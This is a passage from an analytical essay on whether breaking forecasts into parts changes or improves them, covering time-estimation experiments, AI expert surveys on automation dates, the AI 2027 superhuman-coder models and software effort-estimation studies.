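The position of a step can matter as much as its length. In another experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after a run. Those who saw no list estimated 58 minutes on average. The average was 74 minutes when the question mentioned taking off running clothes, which comes first, and 49 when it mentioned putting on the chosen outfit, which comes last. Only the difference between 74 and 49 was significant. (The averages give men and women equal weight.) Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people imagine what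 comes after the named step in more detail than what comes before it. In a follow-up with 67 people, those given the early step reported picturing the task more fully.

The students also listed the activities they had thought of. Those given the late step listed slightly more activities than those who saw no list (4.6 compared with 3.7) but allotted less time to each (8.7 minutes compared with 12.9), so they had imagined the work as quicker rather than forgotten parts of it. After estimating the whole, the students wrote a time beside each activity. This order suits a consistency test, but Hadjichristidis and colleagues don't compare the sum of those times with the estimates of the whole.

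They also argue that naming a typical step makes no difference, because people would have thought of it anyway. When they named taking a shower or getting dressed in an experiment with 125 students, the estimates didn't differ significantly from those given without a list. But a larger experiment might have found an effect. Students reminded of the shower estimated 65 minutes and those without a list 49, and this 16-minute difference is almost the same as the 17-minute difference for taking off running clothes.

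The direction of planning also affects the estimate for the whole task. In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned a task from its end back to its beginning predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards. The fourth experiment also recorded when people finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased.

The steps listed in a survey question may therefore affect AI experts' forecasts. Experts might give earlier dates if asked when AI will do all of a company's coding, "including fixing simple bugs", than if the question mentions redesigning a large system, even though the milestone is the same.

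### Why the parts add up to more

Kruger and Evans's explanation is that people forget some of the steps when they judge a task as a whole. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* likewise gives an incomplete idea of the steps as one reason why people finish later than they predicted. This fits Christmas shopping well, since shoppers can easily forget someone they need to buy for, but it fits the segmentation effect less well. The students in Forsyth and Burt's experiments had descriptions of all three tasks in front of them even when they gave a single estimate, so they could hardly have forgotten a whole task, though they may have overlooked some of the work within one.

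Unlike forgetting, narrowed attention explains how a reminder can shorten an estimate. But it also has trouble explaining the segmentation effect, because both groups saw the same three tasks named. People may give each task fuller attention when they judge it alone, which would fit the results but doesn't predict how large the mismatch should be.

If people pad every estimate with a fixed minimum margin, the sum of three estimates contains two more margins than a single estimate. For the short tasks, the sum exceeded the single estimate by 8.0 and 4.2 minutes, which implies margins of about 4 and 2 minutes. For the long tasks, it exceeded it by 17.7 and 25.7 minutes, which implies about 9 and 13. So the margin can't be a fixed number of minutes. A fixed percentage can't explain the gap either, because adding 20% to every part adds 20% to the whole. People might pad in units that suit the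 job, such as 5 minutes for an errand and 15 for an hour's work. But they have no obvious reason to pad a remembered duration, and the students who watched the videos still gave slightly longer sums.

The remaining explanation is compression, the tendency to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Karl Vierordt described it in 1868 for past durations. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found it for both remembered and predicted durations in tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than 2 minutes and underestimate long ones.

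Compression produces a segmentation effect without any forgetting or padding. Suppose people's estimate of a duration T is a × Tᵇ, where a and b are constants and b is less than 1. If they estimate a task whole, and then as n equal parts, the results are

whole = a × Tᵇ

sum = n × a × (T/n)ᵇ

sum / whole = n^(1 − b)

Forsyth and Burt's long sets took about 5.8 times as long as the short ones, but the students' single estimates were only about 3.5 times as long, so b = ln 3.5 / ln 5.8 ≈ 0.71. With three parts, the sum of the separate estimates should then be about 1.37 times the single estimate, and the four ratios in the table do average 1.37. This match is good evidence for compression because the calculation uses none of the separate estimates, although the calculation compares different students doing different tasks.

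The videos fit much less well. The students overestimated the 2-minute video by about 35% and underestimated the 4-minute one by about 4%. If that trend continued, they would have underestimated the full 9 minutes by more than a third. Yet even the students who estimated the total first underestimated it by only about 4%.

The duration at which people switch from overestimating to underestimating also varies. It was about 2 minutes for Roy and Christenfeld's tasks and 3.5 minutes for the science videos, while König and colleagues cite a threshold of 12.5 minutes. People may be pulling each estimate towards a typical value for the kind of thing they are judging. If so, no single value of b will hold for all tasks.

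Padding and compression would be easier to tell apart if researchers varied the number of parts. The estimates for long tasks fit either a margin of about 11 minutes per estimate or compression with b near 0.71. If students divided the same work into 12 parts instead of three, margins would make the sum of the estimates about three times the estimate of the whole, while compression would make it about twice. If forgetting caused the mismatch, giving both groups a complete list should remove it entirely. Roy and colleagues used three parts in all their studies, as Forsyth and Burt did in 2006, and suggest varying the number in future research.

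### From office tasks to AI milestones

The tasks in these experiments, such as proofreading 13 pages, last from minutes to a few weeks, and people know what the steps are. The researchers also wrote many of the lists of steps themselves, so they could be sure that the parts covered the whole. A forecaster who lists the steps to a superhuman coder can't be sure that her list is complete. If she leaves out steps that she vaguely allowed for when estimating the whole, her sum could be shorter than that estimate even if she overestimates every step she lists.

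Handley and others at Plymouth found that people predicted a task's duration more accurately after doing a substantial part of it, but nobody has experience of crossing the later gaps in the AI 2027 model. Lifland's estimate for each gap also assumes that AI has already closed the earlier ones, whereas delivering letters and buying chocolate are separate tasks.

Wiese and colleagues, citing Moher's research, report that unpacking seems to be less effective for tasks in the distant future, so it may have less effect on forecasts of the many AI milestones that are years away. They also suggest that people who imagine a task as outside observers are more willing to consider obstacles, perhaps because they have no wish to finish it themselves. Most AI forecasters are outside observers, but an engineer at an AI company who estimates when her own team will reach a milestone is not.

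The forecaster in the bug-report example had a sum 60% longer than her whole estimate, a larger mismatch than any in Forsyth and Burt's table. This doesn't show that she is unusually inconsistent, because nobody knows how large a mismatch is usual for a two-year forecast. For seven equal steps, the compression formula gives a sum about 74% longer than the whole with the value of b from the office tasks, and about 9% longer with the value implied by the 5% mismatch for the science videos. A forecaster who wanted to shorten her sum by a correction based on these experiments would have no good reason to choose one figure over the other.

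## Whether AI forecasters' parts agree with their totals

No published study seems to have asked a sample of AI experts how long each step towards a milestone will take and, independently, how long the whole will take. So nobody knows whether the mismatch that psychologists found with errands and videos is larger, smaller or absent when experts forecast AI. The closest evidence comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated when all tasks or all occupations would be automated, and from AI 2027, whose forecasters published an overall date alongside the one they got by adding gaps.

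### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those they reached. To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to a random subset of respondents.

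One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question about the "full automation of labor", defined as "when all occupations are fully automatable", received 774 answers. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, people were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

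The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Answers | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 | 2036 | 2138 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

In 2023, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 24 years, and at every occupation within 93 years. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that outperform people at every task also outperform them at every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. The gap is almost as large in proportion for a 10% chance, at 4 years for tasks and 14 for occupations. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what explains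 it.

### A maximum instead of a sum

Full automation arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable. AI companies work on different occupations in parallel, so the time until full automation is the longest of the times for the separate occupations, not their sum. The surveys therefore can't reveal a segmentation effect, which is a difference between the estimate for a whole task and the sum of the estimates for its parts.

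A simpler check is to compare the median date for each part with the median date for the whole. The whole cannot arrive before any of its parts, so no part's median date should be later than the whole's. This holds however the parts are correlated, whereas showing that a sum of medians is inconsistent with the total requires an assumption about correlation.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey in enough detail to try this. The survey had 352 respondents, 21% of the authors contacted from two machine-learning conferences. The table shows their median forecasts in years from 2016, grouped by where they took their first degree. The paper gives no separate European figure for the last row.

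| Milestone | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| Every occupation | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |
| Every task | not given | 74 | 30 |

The North American answers about occupations are consistent because they put all occupations at 168.6 years, later than the slowest of the four jobs at 123.6. The relevant comparison is with the slowest job, not with the four jobs' sum of 195 years. The Asian answers are inconsistent because they put AI researchers almost five years after all occupations, which include AI researchers.

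Averaging alone can't produce that reversal. If each person thinks machines are at least as likely to master one job as all jobs by any given year, the average probability will also be at least as high for one job. Some people must therefore have contradicted themselves, unless missing answers or the curves the researchers fitted to the answers caused the reversal. But fewer than 100 people answered the question about all occupations, and an Asian subgroup of that size could easily produce a five-year reversal by chance if one or two of them were careless.

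The last row contains a much bigger conflict. North Americans expected machines to outperform people at every task in 74 years but to replace AI researchers in 124, and Asians expected 30 and 109 years. So the mismatch appears even for a single named job, the respondents' own.

The 2023 survey has a milder mismatch within its questions about tasks. About 250 people estimated when machines would reach each of 39 specific achievements. The latest was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, with an even chance in 27 years, three years after the 24-year forecast for machines outperforming people at every task. Both forecasts could be right, because human mathematicians haven't solved those problems either, so a machine could be better than people at everything without having solved one. The next latest was routinely proving theorems fit for a top journal, in 22 years. That leaves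 only two years for every human task that takes machines longer to master than publishable mathematics. If there are several such tasks and their delays are at all independent, 24 years looks too early for machines to outperform people at all of them.

### Why the two dates might differ

Read literally, the definitions don't make occupations harder than tasks, because the question says "every task" without any limit on length, and running a company for five years is a task too. But a respondent could picture a "task" as something that takes an afternoon, and believe that a job is more than a series of such tasks, which is Steve Newman's objection to lists of subtasks. Someone who agrees with him could expect machines to master every short task decades before they can run a company. The two dates would then refer to different milestones and would not be inconsistent.

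Grace and colleagues suggest two other misreadings, based on their experience of testing the questions. People might think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks", or they might estimate when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The physical explanation fits the answers poorly. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Manual trades weren't in the top five. An earlier question had mentioned AI researchers, which may have led some respondents to think of computing. Slow adoption doesn't explain much either. It should delay the automation of every job, but in 2016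 respondents expected truck drivers to be replaceable in 10 to 13 years.

Another difference is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People asked about occupations might have allowed for wars or other disasters. A rough check can assume that the dates for tasks follow a lognormal distribution through the published 10% and 50% points, and that a disruption would stop progress for good. The chance of disruption would then have to be 40% to move the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. Even that very high chance would move the 10% date only from 2027 to about 2029, whereas the answer for occupations was 2037. Temporary disruptions would have to last for decades to explain the gap. The difference in wording probably contributes something, but it can't be the main cause.

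### The effect of naming occupations first

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before people estimated when full automation would arrive, they had estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. According to the 2025 journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, they had also done so for the occupation they had named as one of the last. They had therefore just estimated a date for the hardest occupation to automate that they could think of, and full automation couldn't sensibly come before it.

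People who estimated when AI could do "every task" did not have to look for the hardest one. If they thought of typical tasks, merge bias would make their date too early, because the slowest task may take much longer than a typical one. This would explain why people gave a later date for AI research when asked about it by name than for a category that includes it.

This resembles unpacking, but the effect would be much larger than the one found for everyday tasks. Listing the parts of those tasks changed time estimates by tens of per cent, while the survey's estimates for occupations are nearly four times as long as those for tasks. Unpacking also seems to have less effect on estimates for distant events, so question order may not explain the whole gap without the narrower reading of "task".

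Changing only the format of a question can double the number of years in these forecasts. In the 2023 survey, half of the people gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within stated numbers of years. For the milestone of AI doing every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. This effect can't create the gap between tasks and occupations, because Grace and colleagues used both formats for both milestones and weighted them equally.

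Grace and colleagues also predicted human-level performance in a third way, by asking people what share of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. An area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would, at the same pace, take another 20 years to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, which Grace and colleagues note is close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation.

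The projection is weaker support for the earlier date than it seems, because it is for one area of AI, and a typical area should reach human level before the last one does. A median of 19 years for one area is compatible with 24 years for all areas, but also with 60 or 93 years.

An experiment could test the effect of question order by asking some people about every occupation without the preceding questions, and asking others about every task after they have named the hardest task they can think of and estimated when machines will be able to do it. If order is the main cause, the first change should make forecasts for full automation much earlier, and the second should make forecasts for high-level machine intelligence later. Including the instruction about disruption in both versions would also rule out that instruction as an explanation.

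### How the answers become one date

The 69-year gap also depends on how the researchers combined the answers. They fitted a gamma distribution, another right-skewed curve that suits waiting times, to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ greatly from the median of the individual dates and can be sensitive to how many respondents hold a minority view.

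Suppose a field contains two camps, one with a median forecast of 15 years and the other with a median of 150. Each person's 80% interval runs from about 2.5 times sooner than their median to about 2.5 times later. The averaged forecast reaches 50% after about 29 years if 60% of people belong to the early camp, but after about 78 years if only 40% do. Moving one person in five to the later camp therefore delays the date by about half a century.

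The 69-year gap in the surveys could therefore arise because a fairly small share of researchers switch from decades to centuries when asked about occupations, even if the typical researcher doesn't add 69 years. Those researchers' forecasts would still be inconsistent, but a policymaker would be wrong to take 69 years as the size of a typical expert's error.

The late dates also lie beyond the years many respondents were asked about. In the format that specified numbers of years, people asked about occupations gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years. (For tasks, the last figure was 40, an error from an earlier survey that the researchers kept for comparability.) The 50% date for occupations is 93 years away, so for anyone who thought full automation unlikely within 50 years, the later part of the forecast depends on the shape of the fitted curve. People using the other format named distant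 years themselves, and some wrote "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years, though the exact number did not affect the results.

The comparison of 10% dates is much less susceptible to this problem, because 4 and 14 years are within the range that people considered directly. The date for occupations is still 3.5 times as far away as the date for tasks. So the way of combining answers can exaggerate the gap in years but is unlikely to have created it.

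### AI 2027's models and overall forecasts

The AI 2027 forecast does involve a sum, because its gaps are crossed one after another. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published three kinds of date for the arrival of the superhuman coder. One comes from the benchmarks-and-gaps model and another from the simpler time-horizon-extension model. The third is an overall "all-things-considered" forecast, which draws on both models and on influences outside them. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

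| Forecaster | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

If the overall forecast counts as an estimate of the whole, all three rows show the opposite of the segmentation effect, because the sum of the parts is shorter than the whole. Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median was December 2028, 44 months after publication, and his overall median was somewhere in 2030, 57 to 68 months after publication. His sum was therefore 23% to 35% shorter than the whole. In Forsyth and Burt's office experiments, the sum was 23% to 50% longer.

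But this is weak evidence about how Lifland judges parts and wholes. Testing that would require an estimate of the whole made independently of the parts, and he had seen the models' results when he formed his overall view. The overall forecast also covers more than the models do. Lifland and Jurkovic say it accounts for factors such as geopolitics and the wider economy, but they don't state how many months they added for either. Someone who thinks the model is exactly right, but that a war or recession might delay AI by two years, would produce the same pattern as someone who thinks the gaps are too short.

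The nine-month bug in the progress multiplier, which the forecasters reported only in December 2025, further complicates the comparison. If the same correction applies to Lifland's version, his sum should have been about 53 months, 7% to 22% shorter than his overall forecast. He didn't know about the bug in April 2025, so it may explain part of the apparent disagreement between his judgement and his model.

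There are also very few forecasters, and they didn't work separately. FutureSearch used Lifland's dates for the saturation of RE-Bench, and all of them used the same simulation. Three people at FutureSearch contributed to its overall forecast but only two to its gaps, so even the one-year difference in that row comes from comparing partly different groups of people.

### When different inputs give the same date

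The time-horizon-extension model isn't a whole estimate either, because the forecaster has to guess the required time horizon. Lifland's median guess is 10 years of work and Jurkovic's is a month and a half, yet both their models give 2027.

Part of the reason is a choice about the shape of the trend, which titotal, the physicist who examined the code, considers the weakest part of the model. Lifland gives a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon will take 10% less time than the one before, even without any help from AI. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

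T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and T approaches 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever its starting value and whatever level the forecaster requires.

From the model's starting horizon of 15 minutes, Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. If every doubling took 4.5 months, reaching them would take 45 and 73 months, a gap of 28 months. Because each doubling in the model is shorter than the last, reaching them takes 29 and 37 months, a gap of 8 months, before the model adds any speed-up from AI research assistants. titotal reports a more extreme case, in which a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival year for the superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

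In a joint reply, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have allowed for several curves. They defended the general idea, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that with the median settings, an AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. A company would have nearly the same chips, data and staff after five weeks, so it is hard to see what could change so much.

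If a formula returns roughly the same date for almost any input, agreement between its result and another formula's, or between two forecasters who use it, is poor evidence that their estimates of the parts are compatible. A reader who saw only the medians would not know that Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of about 80 on what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

### RE-Bench and the time-horizon trend

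titotal also found a conflict inside the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which is the closest thing in AI 2027 to a failed consistency test. The model contains two descriptions of the same period. One is the forecasters' date for the saturation of RE-Bench, along with their guess at the time horizon AI will have by then. The other is the trend in time horizons, which also implies when AI will have that horizon.

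titotal puts the median wait for RE-Bench to saturate in Lifland's forecast at about 1.8 years. Lifland's median horizon at that point is 2.7 hours. Going from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours takes about three and a half doublings, so each would take more than six months. Yet Lifland estimated the current doubling time at 4.5 months, and he has it fall to 3 months as soon as RE-Bench saturates. titotal compared the resulting curve to progress that freezes for two years and then starts again.

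On these medians, progress slows by about a third and then doubles in speed, so "freeze" is an exaggeration. At 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach the 2.7-hour horizon after roughly 16 months instead of 22, so Lifland's two descriptions differ by about half a year. Jurkovic's are closer, since his median wait of about a year implies doublings of a little under four months.

Some of Lifland's half-year may come from a change in definition. The time-horizon trend uses METR's human times, while the benchmarks-and-gaps model uses the time top experts would take. The forecasters made this difference explicit only in December 2025. Experts finish sooner, so 15 minutes on METR's scale would be shorter on the expert scale. If it were 7.5 minutes, AI would need one more doubling to reach 2.7 hours, and the implied doubling time would be just under five months. That would remove most of the conflict,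 but nobody has measured the conversion for these tasks.

titotal found a smaller mismatch in the engineering-complexity gap. Lifland calculated it from a doubling time of 3 months, the same figure he uses at saturation. By the time AI reaches this gap, it has gone through about five more doublings, and if each is 10% shorter, the doubling time should be about 1.8 months. (titotal counted eight doublings and arrived at 1.2.) Carrying this through would cut the 3-month gap to just under 2. The mistake hardly affects the date, but it shows how easily someone who estimates steps one at a time can assume different things about the same trend.

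Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they liked this analysis. They agreed that it was plausible they should leave RE-Bench out of the model, and explained that it was partly left over from a version built before METR published its time-horizon paper. They disagreed that the problem undermined their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. A half-year inconsistency in one step doesn't undermine that conclusion when the intervals span decades, but it is a better argument against using two measures for the same stretch of progress.

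### Whether judgement may override a fitted curve

The underlying disagreement is about how a forecaster may use a fitted curve. According to titotal, the RE-Bench curve became nearly irrelevant because the forecasters entered the saturation dates by hand, and presenting it beside the model gave readers the impression that the resulting number came from data rather than judgement.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly, but they strongly favour adjusting a quantitative model by intuition when the model leaves out something relevant.

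Lifland and Jurkovic had good reasons not to use the fitted curve's estimate directly. The interval around the curve reflects only uncertainty about the highest possible score, and they note that they never meant it to represent all their uncertainty. Entering it directly would have made the forecast far too confident. They also knew that the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record on RE-Bench, which the curve did not take into account.

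That last reason offers a fair test of the adjustment because it implies which way the dates should move. No new record means slower progress than the curve predicts, so the forecasters should have moved their dates later. Lifland did extend his interval, to as late as January 2031. Jurkovic's interval runs from August 2025 to November 2026, which is earlier at both ends than the curve's interval of roughly early 2026 to early 2027. He may have had other reasons for his dates, but the published forecast doesn't give them, so readers can't tell whether his adjustment was informed or a hunch.

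titotal's own evidence weakens the case for trusting curves instead. METR's data on time horizons then had only 11 points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Since the data can't choose between them, somebody has to. titotal concludes that forecasts of this kind deserve little trust and that people should prefer plans that work across very different futures. Lifland concludes that judgement is unavoidable and that an imperfect explicit model is better than none. They disagree less about the evidence than about whether to publish a date when the evidence is this thin.

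One commenter on the exchange argued that the technical details were free settings that the forecasters had adjusted until the results matched their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but had probably done it to some extent, and that the number of free settings was a reason to distrust the forecast. In December 2025, the forecasters added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

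Lifland also said that the model influenced the forecasters' overall views. His own expected date moved earlier and then somewhat later as he worked on the model, and Kokotajlo moved his to 2028 in large part because of it. That is a sensible use of a model, but it means that each forecaster's overall view helped shape the estimates of the parts, which then changed that view. To test whether the parts and the total would have agreed independently, someone would have needed to record Lifland's total before he estimated the first gap.

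## Whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate

Even if Lifland had recorded his total before he estimated the first gap, readers could not have used it to tell whether his forecast was accurate. No one seems to have published a test of whether dividing an estimate into parts makes it more accurate for AI milestones. The existing tests use almanac facts, software projects and, most recently, language models' forecasts of news events.

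### Facts from an almanac

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. They randomly assigned people either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate several factors that multiply to give it. For example, one factor for the yearly number of immigrants from Argentina was the US population.

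They scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. The table gives the geometric mean of people's error ratios.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
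| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
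| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Dividing reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, although only three of those improvements were statistically significant. It increased the error for three of the four small ones. (The 1.86 for car accidents may be a mistake. The published quartiles put a quarter of those estimates at least 20 times too low, which alone would make the mean at least 2.1.)

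MacGregor and Armstrong say decomposition improved estimates of large quantities roughly 20-fold, but they got the 20 by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one ratio by the other gives an average improvement of four- to fivefold. By the same calculation, decomposition roughly doubled the error for small quantities.

Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment found a similar contrast. For six large quantities that people disagreed about, decomposing the estimate reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For five smaller quantities that people agreed about more, it increased the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

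Decomposition failed for Argentine immigrants because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole. One part was the US population, a much larger number than the one they were trying to estimate, and the typical estimate of it was wrong by a factor of almost two. For wheat, people disagreed less about the parts than about the whole, and decomposition made their estimates more accurate.

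Agreement between estimates can be misleading, though. The middle half of the direct guesses for car accidents ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, which was fairly close agreement but far too low. The estimates from people who divided the question varied more, but the middle half, from 1.2 million to 63 million, contained the true figure.

Dividing was also better at preventing very large errors than at producing precise answers. Across all ten quantities, 10.9% of direct estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of divided ones. Both groups were much too confident, expecting 38.9% and 32.6% of their answers, respectively, to be that close.

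### Errors that cancel and errors that compound

These people multiplied their parts, whereas a timeline forecaster mostly adds them. Suppose that each of the three steps in the bug-report example, estimated at 6, 10 and 8 months, has a typical error of 30%, and that the errors are independent. They partly cancel in the sum, which has a typical error of

√(1.8² + 3² + 2.4²) / 24 ≈ 18%

If the forecaster multiplied three estimates with the same relative errors, the typical error of the product would be more than 50%. The difference is even larger if all three estimates are 30% too high, because the sum is then also 30% too high, but the product is 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the true value.

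Adding estimates is therefore safer than multiplying them, but its potential benefit is smaller. People who multiplied could replace a number in the millions with smaller or more familiar ones. Splitting two years into three periods of about eight months hardly changes the size of the numbers a forecaster has to judge, so it helps only if they know more about the steps than about the whole.

An AI timeline can involve both multiplying and adding estimates. Lifland multiplied three guesses to get his 6-month median for the feedback-loops gap. If each guess were 20% too high, the errors would compound and make the gap 73% too high, or about 2.5 months above a true value of 3.5. That excess is only about 6% of his 42.5-month total, because adding the other estimates dilutes the error.

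### Software projects

In two experiments for *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate how long they would take to complete specific software projects, both as a whole and by subtask. According to Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, dividing the work made the estimates more accurate in one experiment but not in the other.

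Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of the students' distributions, where hardly any should have been. Dividing the work did not help, and neither did training, different wording or a different order of questions. A procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits did reduce the problem. Listing more steps won't make the range in an AI timeline forecast realistic, so forecasters probably have to widen it deliberately.

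For his own study, Jørgensen paid a large IT consultancy for seven teams of professionals, each with a project manager and one or two developers, 17 people in all. The teams estimated two of the company's own projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 working hours and which none of them knew. Each team estimated one project by adding up its activities and the other as a whole, by comparing it with earlier projects. He reversed the assignment for some teams so that each project was estimated both ways.

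Adding up estimates for each activity gave a smaller average error than estimating the project as a whole, at 23% versus 45% for the larger project and 31% versus 55% for the smaller one. But the results differed greatly between teams. Only two of the seven teams recalled similar projects and knew how much work those had taken. The table shows the average errors for those two teams and the other five separately.

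| Teams | Summed estimate | Whole estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two that recalled similar projects and their effort | 27% | 12% |
| Five that did not | 26% | 67% |

The advantage of dividing the work comes entirely from the five teams that could not recall how long a similar project had taken. Two of them did remember a similar project, but their estimates for the work as a whole were still wrong by 60% and 109%, so remembering a project without its duration was evidently not enough to make the estimate accurate.

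With so few teams, these figures can only suggest an explanation. Jørgensen treated the study as exploratory and didn't test the differences for statistical significance. The teams were used to adding up activities, and he gave them 90 minutes to estimate a project that way but only 60 to estimate it as a whole. The company's original planners, who also added up activities, had done better than the teams did with either method, with errors of 7% and 8%.

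The sums had been longer than the whole estimates for office tasks, but here they were shorter on average, at 1,406 hours compared with 1,413 for the larger project and 999 compared with 1,191 for the smaller. (Jørgensen gives the last figure as 1,091, but the individual estimates average 1,191.) Both methods overestimated on average, perhaps because the projects were smaller than the company's usual ones. Jørgensen points out that when people tend to overestimate, a team that forgets some activities may get closer to the truth. On a project that people tend to underestimate, the same omission would make the estimate worse.

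Moløkken found the opposite in a thesis that Jørgensen also describes. Software professionals who added up estimates for each activity were more optimistic and less accurate than those who estimated the whole. But 90% of the people in technical roles chose to add up activities, while 75% of those in non-technical roles chose to estimate the whole. The difference in accuracy may therefore have come from the people rather than the method.

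Jørgensen's recordings suggest that decomposition might help by getting teams to spend more time understanding the project. Teams spent 49% of their discussion on this when they estimated the project's activities, compared with 31% when they estimated the whole. However, they rarely gave evidence for the individual numbers. One project leader thought some screens would take about 40 hours. The developer disagreed, and within a few sentences they had moved to 112 hours and then settled on 100. That team's final estimate was 760 hours, only 1% below the actual figure.

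### What a finished project includes

The total time for a finished project includes unplanned work, waiting, and making and fixing mistakes. A list of steps covers only what its author thought of, plus any time she adds for surprises. Comparing a new project with finished ones therefore allows for omissions even if nobody identifies them.

Reference class forecasting is a systematic version of this approach. Planners collect comparable projects and base the prediction on the distribution of their outcomes. Suppose the company in the bug-report example has planned many similar projects by adding up steps, and that half of them took at least 1.5 times as long as planned and one in ten took at least 2.5 times as long. The forecaster can then adjust her 24-month estimate to a median of 36 months, with a one in ten chance of 60 or more, without knowing what will go wrong.

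Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that this method reduced time and cost overruns in large construction projects. In a smaller-scale study, people who based their predictions on how long earlier tasks had taken showed no optimistic bias. But Wiese and colleagues note that forecasters can readily identify comparable projects in relatively few situations.

The projects also have to be very similar. Jørgensen's teams struggled to compare the sizes of old and new projects, and he concludes that estimators learn poorly from a project that is, for example, twice as large. A single past project can also mislead if it went unusually well.

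For AI, the closest equivalent may be the trend in time horizons, because it reflects every improvement that helped systems complete longer tasks, including those nobody would have listed. The trend doesn't account for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. Forecasters could estimate the delay these differences add by measuring, for earlier benchmarks, the time between AI solving the benchmark and AI doing the work it was meant to represent. But they would have to choose which benchmarks to include, and leaving out those where AI still can't do the work would make the typical delay look too short.

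In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen advises organisations to make independent estimates of a project, one of the whole and one built from its parts, and to combine estimates from different methods. This is sensible if the methods tend to make different mistakes, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. In one study he reviews, of 145 software maintenance tasks, averaging the results of two methods was no more accurate than using expert estimates alone.

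### Language models that answer subquestions

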